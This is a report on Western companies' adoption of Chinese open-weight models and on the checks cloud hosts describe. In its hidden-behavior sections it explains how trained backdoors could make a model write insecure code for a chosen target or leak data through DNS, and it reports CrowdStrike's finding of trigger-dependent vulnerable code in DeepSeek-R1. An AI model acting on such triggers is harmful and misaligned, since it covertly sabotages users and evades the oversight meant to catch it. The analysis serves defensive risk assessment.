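# Western companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models and the checks behind it

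## Open-weight models, who runs them, and what hidden behavior means

Chinese open-weight AI models are language models that developers in China publish as files anyone can download, run and alter. The three families that come up most often in the Western debate are DeepSeek, made by a Hangzhou startup of the same name that grew out of a hedge fund; Qwen, made by the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba; and Kimi, made by the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Western interest rose sharply after January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some American companies now build products on Chinese models and some cloud platforms rent out access to them, while other companies and several governments forbid them. Much of the disagreement is about whether a company that runs such a model can know what its developer trained into it.

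### What a developer publishes and what it withholds

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input. They are set during training, when a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Later rounds of training use example answers and scores to turn the model into an assistant. The weights then stay the same until someone trains the model again.

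An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though its training data is usually not released. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reserves the stricter term "fully open-source" for models that also come with their code and training data. Meinhardt and colleagues note that few developers release all three.

DeepSeek-R1 shows what developers of open-weight models usually release and what they withhold. DeepSeek (2025) announced it as "fully open-source" and released it under the MIT License, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. The OSAI Index, a Dutch-funded project that grades the openness of models part by part, found the weights free to download and the architecture described in fair detail. It found little about the training data beyond two figures: 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Chinese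 and English text for the base model, and 1.5 million items for the later rounds of training. DeepSeek's public code repository for R1 contained no training code. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that the base model learned from plain web pages and e-books, but found no list of them.

DeepSeek published a good deal about its method. The technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the formulas, the learning rates and the number of training steps. It also reports that DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, and used them to train the component that scored R1's answers for safety. Outsiders can't inspect those examples, which matters because a developer who wanted to plant a behavior in a model would most naturally do so through its training examples.

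The other families follow much the same pattern. According to ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, the developers of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek usually publish the weights and the code for running the models, but keep the complete training data and underlying code private. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights, and Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has one trillion weights, that July.

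### Four ways to use a Chinese model

The simplest way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own app or its API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive an answer. DeepSeek opened both for R1 on the day it released the weights. Everything a user types into either goes to DeepSeek. The privacy policy that Stanford CRFM quotes covers prompts, uploaded files, chat history, device identifiers and approximate location. The data may physically travel to China, where, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, the government or corporate competitors might obtain them by legal or other means. DeepSeek also controls the model. In its release notice, it told programmers to request R1 under the name "deepseek-reasoner", but DeepSeek decides which weights that name refers to. It can replace the model or filter its answers without the customer changing any code.

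A company can instead use a Western host, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Hosts include the large cloud platforms and smaller specialists. Prompts go to the host, and the Chinese developer receives nothing. The host decides which version to run, whether to compress it to save money and what filters to put around it. Moonshot or Alibaba can publish a new version but cannot change the host's copy of the old one. The adopter, meaning the company that uses the model in its products or internal work, has to rely on the host to say which copy is running.

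An adopter can also run the model without a separate host, by downloading the weights to servers that it owns or rents, with no connection to the developer. Its data stay on those servers, and the model changes only when the adopter changes it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that a user who holds the weights can work offline, and that no foreign provider can cut off access. However, the downloaded file may not be the developer's own. Third parties quickly repackage new models in compressed formats, and *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors in open-weight models, observes that many local users run these versions. Whoever makes one could train hidden behavior into it. Anyone who handled the weights before the download could therefore have altered the model.

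The fourth route, through a derivative model, is the hardest to see from outside. A developer makes a derivative model by training another model's weights further, and often releases the result under a new name. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* gives the base as Kimi K2.5. The vendor of such a product sees the customer's data, as does any host the vendor rents from. The vendor can also retrain or replace the model at any time. Moonshot can do neither, but the vendor starts from the model Moonshot trained, and a customer may not know that Moonshot was involved.

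A model can also acquire behavior from another model by training on its answers, without copying its weights. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested R1 for political bias in the code it wrote and found nearly the same bias, often in a more extreme form, in the distilled version built on Llama. Knowing where a model's weights came from is useful, but it would not have warned anyone about the bias in this case, because Llama comes from Meta, an American company.

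### Three questions that buyers run together

Public argument about these models tends to group together security concerns that no single check can cover. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Select Committee, told Jones in one sentence that the models come out of a censorship regime, introduce hidden vulnerabilities and put Americans' data at risk. Each of these concerns may be fair. It helps buyers to ask separately where the data go, whether the file is safe to load, and whether the model behaves as intended on every input.

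Where a company's data go depends on how it accesses the model and has almost nothing to do with the weights. A company that moves from DeepSeek's app to an American host can keep using the same model, but its data go somewhere else. Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security firm Flare, told ITPro what to find out before adopting any model: where it runs, what data leave the company, who operates the servers, how updates arrive and whether anyone can audit the model independently. A company can answer all but the last of these from contracts, network logs and a diagram of the system.

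The file that stores a model's weights poses a separate risk. Some older formats can carry program code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, and security researchers have found malicious files of this type on public download sites. Newer formats prevent this by storing only numbers, but the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the safer format "does not address malicious model behavior".

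The remaining risk is the model's behavior. A company can download a clean file, run it on its own servers, send nothing to China, and still get bad code from the model. Oliver Simonnet of the security firm CultureAI told ITPro that self-hosting reduces some privacy risks but leaves biases and technical weaknesses in place. The model's behavior can also put data at risk. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) presents an attack on an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use other software. The attack is in the agent's weights and leaks data through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. Keeping the model off the developer's servers would not by itself stop such a leak.

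### Hidden behavior and triggers

Hidden behavior is behavior that a developer deliberately trained into a model to appear only under conditions that rarely occur in ordinary use or testing. The trigger is the input or circumstance that sets it off. Security researchers usually call the behavior and its trigger together a backdoor.

Suppose a developer wants a coding model to write weaker code for only one bank, the fictional Northfield. The developer adds programming requests that mention Northfield to the training data, paired with answers that work but leave out a safety check, such as the one that stops website visitors from typing commands into a form. The rest of the training data is unchanged, so the model writes sound code for everyone else. When a Northfield engineer mentions the bank in a request, the model leaves out the check. The code still runs, so nobody has an obvious reason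 to examine it closely. The trigger here is a name, but it could as easily be a date, a phrase in a document or the presence of a certain tool.

Hidden behavior like this seems easy to plant. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites attacks on the stage of training that uses example requests and answers, which succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with very little added text. Noticing the behavior is harder. A standard coding test of a thousand ordinary tasks would not mention Northfield, so the model's score would reflect only its ordinary coding ability. According to *SilentCall*, benchmarks miss backdoors because they average over ordinary use.

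No one has shown that a Chinese developer has deliberately put a backdoor in a model. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was "no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors" in advanced AI systems. How reassuring this is depends on how likely existing checks are to find one.

The nearest published case is the bias that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in R1. Its researchers took 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the model's standing instructions about who the code was for, such as a company in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs. They tested 121 combinations of phrases with five attempts at each task, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and used a second language model to grade the code. R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with no added phrase and 27.2 percent of the time when the instructions said the code was for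 an industrial control system based in Tibet.

This looks a lot like the Northfield example, but it probably isn't hidden behavior in the sense used here, because the definition requires intent. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training to satisfy Chinese content rules had left the model with negative associations for certain names, which affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike also said it lacked the information to establish the cause, although it had run the weights itself. The cause makes little practical difference to a customer in Tibet, but it affects how anyone would find the next case. CrowdStrike's researchers could guess which topics to try, whereas a developer who meant to conceal a trigger would presumably pick one that nobody would guess.

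Weak safety training is a separate problem, in which developers do a poor job of training models to refuse certain requests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, has tested several Chinese models for this. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, one DeepSeek model complied with every CAISI request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That is a serious defect, but a tester can find it in an afternoon by making such requests. Safety training also varies from model to model. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, none of the publicly available attacks for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. It also seemed to resist the testers' own attempts longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones.

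Overt censorship is different again because users can see it. R1 refused 45 percent of CrowdStrike's requests to write code for Falun Gong, the spiritual movement that Beijing bans. In some of these cases, the model wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning but still refused. CrowdStrike ran the bare model without DeepSeek's app or API, so these refusals, which depend on a trigger, must have been trained into the weights. By contrast, CrowdStrike needed thousands of graded answers to show that the same model wrote weaker code for Tibet under similar conditions.

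### Why reading the weights does not reveal behavior

Publishing the source code of ordinary software often helps reviewers find hidden behavior, and people used to open-source software may expect the same of open-weight models. Anyone can read open-source code and suggest improvements, as Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* notes. To make an ordinary program treat Northfield differently, a programmer would have to put an instruction in the source code, such as "if the customer is Northfield, skip the check." A skilled programmer can disguise that instruction, but a reviewer who reaches it can work out what it does.

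Weights contain no such line. To produce each word, the computer turns the input into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through layer after layer of weights. What the model has learned about Northfield is spread across many weights, which also take part in grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model does. A person who opened the file would see only decimal numbers. R1 has 671 billion of them, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A far shorter list would be just as unreadable, because no single number stands for a rule.

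*Model-as-a-Trojan* claims that a conditional behavior in the weights is indistinguishable from any other capability until the trigger appears. That is probably too strong, since *SilentCall* describes an audit that works on the weights themselves. But the audit requires comparing the suspect model with a second model that is known to be clean and was trained by the same recipe. *SilentCall* tests the audit on two sizes of one model family, with one trigger and one harmful action, and does not test how far the two recipes could differ before the comparison failed. An adopter of R1 would have to build the clean model without DeepSeek's training data or code.

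## How much Western companies use Chinese models

Estimates of how much Western companies use Chinese models differ about tenfold. In July 2026, Chinese models handled roughly 60 percent of the text that American companies sent through one popular marketplace for developers. That month, only 6.1 percent of American businesses that paid for AI were paying for the kind of platform that offers such models. Both figures may well be accurate, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of companies, and a few companies use far more AI than the rest.

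### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is an American marketplace that passes developers' requests to competing models and measures use in tokens. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Chinese models received 4.5 percent of tokens in the first half of 2025. From February 8, 2026, US companies sent them more than 30 percent every week, with a peak of 46 percent. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of about 60 percent for July. CNBC and Bloomberg may have counted differently, but both found a steep rise.

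A November 2026 report by two House committees also gives a figure of 60 percent, but for a slightly different measure. According to the report, as quoted in a Lawfare column (Uren 2026), 60 percent of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That total includes American open-weight models, so the Chinese share must have been somewhat lower.

Worldwide figures are higher. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) cites the tracker Five Badgers, which attributed 73 percent of OpenRouter's tokens to Chinese developers and 19 percent to American ones in the latest week it had covered by December 3. A single model can account for much of a week's total. One DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion of OpenRouter's 252 trillion tokens in the week to November 29, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*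 (2026).

Some press reports count only the models on OpenRouter's leaderboard. etnet put Chinese use at 11.9 times American use that week, but its comparison covers nine models and leaves out about 72 trillion tokens. The Five Badgers shares imply a ratio of just under four. Dataconomy (2026) made a similar mistake in February, when it gave Chinese models 61 percent of "total token consumption." That figure, 5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion tokens, covers only the ten most-used models.

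### Companies that pay

Ramp, an American expense platform, can see what its business customers pay for. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, counts those that pay model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including Chinese ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) put these companies at 4.5 percent of businesses that spend on AI in January 2026 and 5.8 percent in June. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports a share of 6.1 percent in July, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports 6.4 percent in August, or 3.6 percent of all businesses on Ramp.

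Kharazian calls this measure an "imperfect proxy," and it can err in both directions. The platforms also sell closed models, so he thinks fewer companies use open ones than the measure indicates. But the count would probably leave out companies that rent Kimi through a large cloud platform or subscribe to Cursor, because they pay the cloud provider or Cursor instead. Inc. Russia (2026) describes the sample as more than 85,000 American companies that use digital financial tools more than most, and notes that it can miss free models and employees' personal subscriptions.

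Ramp's data on direct payments to DeepSeek give an even lower figure. The Decoder (2026) reports that 0.3 percent of American companies on Ramp paid DeepSeek during the excitement of January 2025, and that the share soon fell to 0.1 percent. These figures leave out companies that run DeepSeek's models through a Western host or on their own servers.

The companies that pay model-serving platforms are unusually heavy users of AI. In June, Ramp found that they spent a median of $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that spend on AI. Of these companies, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so few seem to have abandoned American models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic to 1 percent of companies. If open-model use is even roughly as concentrated, a few percent of companies could account for most of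 the tokens on a developer marketplace.

Large companies seem to have moved more slowly. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quoted Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, on clients' use of open-weight models: "I don't see it at scale at this point." Likens did see experiments, and said the subject was among his clients' top three topics of conversation. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed chief information officers at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies and concluded in January that a small group of leading developers still dominated, despite predictions that many new models would level the field.

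A later survey seems to suggest the opposite. In September 2026, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a poll of 400 American business decision-makers who together controlled more than $4 billion in AI spending. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones. Kimi received 61 percent, DeepSeek 15 percent, Z.ai's GLM 11 percent and Qwen 3 percent. Meta's Llama, the leading Western open model, received 7 percent.

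The 89 percent is a share of a small market. Menlo estimated the use of open models at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, at an average price of $0.13 per million tokens. That works out to about $4.5 billion a year, whereas companies spent $122.7 billion on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026. The comparison is rough because use grew quickly during the year and the figures may not cover exactly the same customers. Still, Chinese models probably accounted for only a few percent of American companies' spending on AI models.

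The same survey helps explain why use looks so much higher when measured in tokens than in customers. Closed models cost an average of $0.70 per million tokens. At the survey's prices for open and closed models, a company that split its budget equally between the two would send about 84 percent of its tokens to open models. Agents widen this gap further because they work through many steps on their own and use tokens at each one. 观察者网 reports that agents now account for 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter.

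### Downloads and use that leaves no bill

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, counts downloads. The Decoder cites a December 2025 report that found Chinese models had overtaken American ones there for the first time, with more than 44 percent of all downloads of popular new models. Download counts capture some of the self-hosting that OpenRouter and Ramp miss, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone uses a model, because a download that is never opened counts as much as one that a bank runs for a million customers.

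Because of self-hosting, actual use could be much higher than the billing data show. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China Select Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used" in the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. In a passage quoted by Uren, they warned that router data alone could "drastically understate" it. Derivative models also make use harder to track. By late 2025, Alibaba counted more than 170,000 models built on Qwen alone, according to The Wire China.

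The committees' warning is a good reason to treat the low figures as minimums, but no one knows how much larger the total is.

Consumers, by contrast, seem to use American models much more than Chinese ones. UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models had more than 90 percent of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, and 81 percent of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. These figures mostly reflect people's choice of chatbot and don't count a company's use of Kimi inside its own software.

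There is much less data on Europe. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* describes a 2025 study of OpenRouter that ranked Germany third in the world by tokens, behind the United States and Singapore and just ahead of China. German developers evidently use OpenRouter heavily, but the ranking does not show which models they choose.

### The claim about 80 percent of startups

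Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that a startup that pitches with open-weight models has roughly an 80 percent chance of running on Chinese ones, according to the newsletter Memorandum. People often misquote this as 80 percent of American startups using Chinese models, but the estimate excludes startups that build only on closed models. If a quarter of all startups used open-weight models, for example, Casado's figure would mean that about one startup in five used a Chinese model.

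The estimate also comes from a single investor, who presumably based it on companies seeking funding. Menlo's survey nevertheless supports the narrower claim that companies choosing an open model usually choose a Chinese one, since it found a similar Chinese share among larger buyers of open models. Most spending still goes to closed models.

### Why companies choose them

Companies most often mention price as their reason for using Chinese models, though estimates of the saving vary widely. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*) that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. The House report, as Uren summarizes it, puts the gap at up to 30 times. These multiples probably come from comparing a small, fast model with an expensive flagship. In August 2026, for instance, Z.ai announced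 prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens.

A company choosing between models of similar ability would save less. OpenRouter's Justin Summerville told CNBC that Chinese open models were 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the top American ones, so the American models cost 2.5 to 10 times as much. Quartz reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a prominent test of agents, at about one-fifth of the price. Menlo's averages also give a price ratio of about five.

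| Comparison | How many times more the American or closed model costs |
|---|---|
| Top American models against Chinese open models on OpenRouter | 2.5 to 10 |
| Opus 4.8 against GLM-5.2 | about 5 |
| Average closed model against average open model, Menlo | about 5.4 |
| Largest gap in the House report | 30 |
| Krikorian's upper figure for routine tasks | 50 |

Cheaper models are adequate for much corporate work. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find sales leads, told Fortune (2026) that the vast majority of users "need something good enough." Demand may be shifting toward work that cheaper models can handle. Inc. Russia reports that customer support grew from 0.8 percent of companies' AI spending on Ramp in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October, and that companies often choose cheaper models for it.

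These comparisons all use per-token rental prices. As Uren points out, the House report does not estimate the cost of self-hosting, which can be considerable. The weights are free, but a company must still pay for servers and for staff to test and maintain the system. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, told Kulp that open models become an obvious option once a company has a decent amount of traffic and wants to cut its costs. A company with little traffic might easily spend more on the setup than it saves.

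How long the price advantage will last is uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee argue that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support to create dependence. DeepSeek did lose 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to accounts that Nolan relays from The Information, but its API business had a gross margin of 82.9 percent. It was apparently charging far more than it cost to run the models. Western companies that host the models also pay their own running costs, whatever help the developer received. Developers can still change the terms on future models, and the committees note that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

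Prices for American AI models are falling too. Ramp found that the average price its customers paid per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of price cuts.

Some companies also value the freedom to retrain the model on their own documents or customer conversations, though so far they are a minority. 观察者网 reports that 10 percent of AI developers in Menlo's survey retrained models in 2026, up from 6 percent the year before, and that 91 percent of those who did relied on outside partners.

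Open-weight models attract companies that would never use a Chinese developer's own service, because the companies can keep control of their data. In a July 2025 survey by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reported by The Wire China, up to 82 percent of users were open to Chinese models if the servers were outside China. Beltagy told Kulp that financial and healthcare companies like open models because they can keep data on their own premises. Companies have also turned to Chinese models because they worry about losing access to closed ones. Quartz reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI held back several models under government pressure and Anthropic spent weeks in a dispute with the Trump administration over export restrictions, leaving many businesses looking for alternatives.

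A comparable American open-weight model would offer the same control, but companies had few to choose from for most of 2026. Nolan cites a Hugging Face finding that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese developer in almost every month of the year. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese open models "tend to perform better" but that she did not know whether Tanium would want to offer them to its customers.

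American developers have begun to respond. In October, Nvidia and the startup Reflection released open models for companies to run on their own servers, and Reflection started with more than 40 partners, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, cut their prices the same week. Amazon released its first open-weight model around the start of December. The surveys and spending data are from before that release, so they can't show whether companies will switch.

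## What cloud platforms host and what they say they checked

When a company rents a Chinese model from a Western host, the host's checks may be the only ones anyone makes before employees start using it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all host DeepSeek models and make specific promises about customers' data. They have published far less about how the models behave, though Microsoft has given the most detail. None seems to have stated publicly that it searched a Chinese model in its catalog for hidden behavior, but they may have done so without announcing it.

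### Microsoft's launch of DeepSeek-R1

Microsoft began offering R1 on January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released it, through Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry), the model catalog of its Azure cloud. Microsoft wrote in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that R1 had been through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations," including automated tests of the model's behavior and "extensive security reviews." Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Microsoft did not say in the post who ran the tests, what they tried or how R1 did.

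Microsoft officials also gave a slightly different description, which Foley (2025) quotes in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*: "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning." If the red-teaming was automated, a program probably generated many of the attacks, which would make sense because Microsoft had at most nine days with the public weights. Such a program can try a great many known attacks in that time, but it would be much less likely to find something like the bias that CrowdStrike later found by guessing which topics to try.

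In a post on security products two weeks after the launch, Microsoft (2025) repeated its assurance about testing and added that its hosting safeguards were "designed to keep customer data within Azure's secure boundaries."

Each model in Microsoft's catalog has a card, a page that describes its uses and limits. On the card for *DeepSeek-R1*, Microsoft warns that it and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models," meaning that R1 appears to have had less training to make its answers safe. R1 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety tests and on jailbreak tests, which measure how easily users can get a model to break its rules. Microsoft advises customers to use its content filter and run their own evaluations. In its launch post, Microsoft said that it had tested R1 but didn't mention that R1 had done poorly.

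Microsoft gives the same warning on its cards for *DeepSeek V3*, *DeepSeek V3.1* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The V3.2 card includes no scores and does not name the tests, so customers can't tell how large the gap is or whether it matters for their work. The warning is still more useful than the launch post, because in it Microsoft reports an unfavorable result about a product it sells.

### What Microsoft scans for

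Microsoft's fullest account of its checks is a post about securing the models in Foundry, which lists four scans it runs on its "highest-visibility models" before release. One looks for malicious code in the model's files, and another for known and newly discovered security flaws. A third, called "backdoor detection," looks for signs of supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software before it reaches the user. The last checks the model's layers and numbers for tampering or corruption.

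The scans appear to come from HiddenLayer, which sells security tools for AI. Dang, a HiddenLayer vice president who co-wrote an earlier Microsoft post, describes the same checks in nearly the same words. He writes that HiddenLayer's scanner checks open models before they enter Azure's curated collection. In its own post, Microsoft limits the scans to its most prominent models and tells customers to look for a mark on the model's card.

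Microsoft's "backdoor detection" scan does not seem to cover backdoors trained into a model, so its name could easily mislead a buyer. Microsoft's examples of what the scan looks for are "arbitrary code execution and network calls," meaning a file that runs commands or contacts another computer. The model's file in the Northfield example would do neither. The check for tampering might also miss this backdoor, because the weights would be exactly the ones the developer meant to publish.

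Microsoft wrote that it went further for R1. Teams of experts would "tear apart the software" by reading its source code and attacking it as an adversary would. Reading the source code could well expose a flaw in the software that loads and runs R1, but not a behavior trained into its weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in a model's files and hidden behavior in its weights as separate threats. It presents Foundry's malware scanning as a defense against malicious code. For hidden behavior, it introduces a research scanner that tries to reconstruct a model's triggers from the weights. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights, a small fraction of R1's size, and did not report running it on any Chinese model in Foundry.

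### Brad Smith's Senate testimony

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a stronger claim about R1 at a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025. When Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked how the United States should approach AI models from adversarial countries, Smith distinguished DeepSeek's app, which Microsoft does not let its employees use, from the model. Because the model was open source, he said, Microsoft could "go in it, analyze it and change the code in the model" to "remove the harmful side effects." The quotations are from Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), which is lightly edited.

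Reporters interpreted Smith's testimony about the model differently. According to Dataconomy's *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft blocked DeepSeek app for employees* (2025), Smith revealed that Microsoft had modified the model, but there were no details of the changes. Tiber Creek Group's (2025) summary of the hearing reports only that open source lets developers analyze the code and remove harmful effects. Smith said "it was possible for us" to make the change, which strictly describes an ability, but the more natural reading is that Microsoft had made it.

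It is also unclear what Microsoft changed. Since weights contain no code to correct, Smith was probably speaking loosely about further training. He may have meant MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that Microsoft retrained to reduce Chinese censorship and harmful answers. Even for that version, Microsoft warns in *MAI DS R1* that earlier limitations remain, "including security considerations."

Microsoft lists the ordinary R1 on Azure separately from the altered model, and Smith did not say they were the same. The passage in Microsoft's model card for R1 that warns of its weaknesses does not mention any repair. A customer who chose R1 from the catalog therefore had no good reason to assume that Microsoft had changed it.

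Microsoft also already knew about the side effects Smith mentioned. He had just named two concerns about the app: data going to China and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Addressing these doesn't require finding a behavior that nobody suspects, because moving the model to American servers deals with the data, and engineers can test for propaganda by asking about subjects they already know.

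### Later DeepSeek and Kimi models on Azure

Microsoft has added Chinese models steadily since then. It announced Kimi K2 Thinking on December 8, 2025 (Savage, 2025), and added DeepSeek-V3.2 a week later. Kimi K2.5 came on February 6, 2026 (Savage, 2026, *Kimi-K2.5 Now in Microsoft Foundry*). Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 followed that spring, and K2.7 Code, a version of Kimi for programmers, came in June. A more recent Azure price list also includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

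As the catalog grew, Microsoft's announcements became less specific about checks on the models themselves.

| Model | Year | How Microsoft described its checks or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1 | 2025 | "Azure's safety evaluations" and "automated security reviews" |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2025 | "Azure-grade security" |
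| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | "Built-in safety and governance controls" |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | "Security and compliance controls" |

Microsoft wrote that it had tested DeepSeek R1, citing red-teaming and "extensive" security reviews. In the equivalent sentence for the R1-0528 update, it didn't mention red-teaming and described the security reviews as "automated." For Kimi K2.6, Microsoft (2026) instead listed features of its Foundry platform. Microsoft wrote that the DeepSeek V4 models "inherit the platform's enterprise-grade capabilities," which would be equally true of any other model in Foundry, however it had been trained.

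Microsoft may still test models as much as it did before. It added R1 to Azure at the height of public alarm about DeepSeek, and described its expert review as an extra step for "especially high-visibility models." By 2026 adding another Chinese model was routine, and the company may have run its usual tests without thinking them worth announcing. But customers now have less information about what Microsoft did to check a particular model.

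On Microsoft's cards for Kimi, *Kimi-K2-Thinking* and *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), the entry under safety evaluations reads "The provider has not supplied this information." The provider is Moonshot, so Microsoft may still have run its own tests, but on the DeepSeek V3.2 card it reported its own findings in the same entry. The K2.6 card has 33 rows of scores for abilities such as coding, mathematics and reading charts, and none for safety.

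Microsoft does give one specific warning on both Kimi cards, that each model has an elevated risk of producing text that Microsoft's filter for protected material, such as copyrighted work, would block. Presumably someone ran the models against that filter.

Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.7-Code* (2026) describes the model as "Secure and managed by Microsoft." The same phrase appears on the cards for other Chinese models that Microsoft sells directly, where it introduces a sentence about licensing, support and not depending on third parties. A customer can learn from it who to contact when the service breaks, but very little about the code that Kimi writes.

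### Fireworks inside Microsoft's catalog

Fireworks AI, an American company that specializes in running open models, sells access to some of the models in Microsoft's Foundry catalog. Microsoft listed Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 among them, although it also sells both directly. Kimi K3 reached Azure customers through Fireworks in July 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft handles billing, user accounts and governance, while Fireworks supplies the software and computing capacity that run the model.

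The two routes come with different assurances about data. For models it sells directly, Microsoft promises "no third-party dependencies." Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5*, the card for the Fireworks version of the model, warns that Microsoft shares data with Fireworks and that different compliance and data-handling rules apply. Customers are responsible for deciding whether that sharing suits them. The arrangement doesn't send data to Moonshot, but a customer's security team might approve "Kimi K2.5 on Azure" without noticing that the catalog has two versions, one that Microsoft sells directly and one that involves Fireworks.

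Fireworks customers can also bring their own retrained versions of open models to Foundry. Microsoft did not choose these weights, and anything it learned from checking the original model may no longer apply.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon offered R1 on January 30, 2025, a day after Microsoft. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) could get it through the marketplace of Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, or import the weights themselves. On March 10, AWS announced a version that it would run for customers, in *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). It later added DeepSeek-V3.2.

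AWS promised in *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* that it would not share users' inputs or the model's outputs with any model provider. It makes the same promise for all of Bedrock in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, and adds that no one will use the data to train base models. AWS also promises on its page about open-weight models that data will stay in the region the customer picks, so that data from a model in a European Union region, for example, will stay in the EU.

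AWS left checks of the model's behavior to the customer. In its R1 announcement, it did not claim to have red-teamed the model or scanned its weights. It told customers to check R1's output for bias and monitor the results, and it "strongly" recommended two of its own products for the purpose. One, Guardrails, filters the model's inputs and outputs. The other helps customers score a model for accuracy, robustness and toxicity, using AWS's test data or their own.

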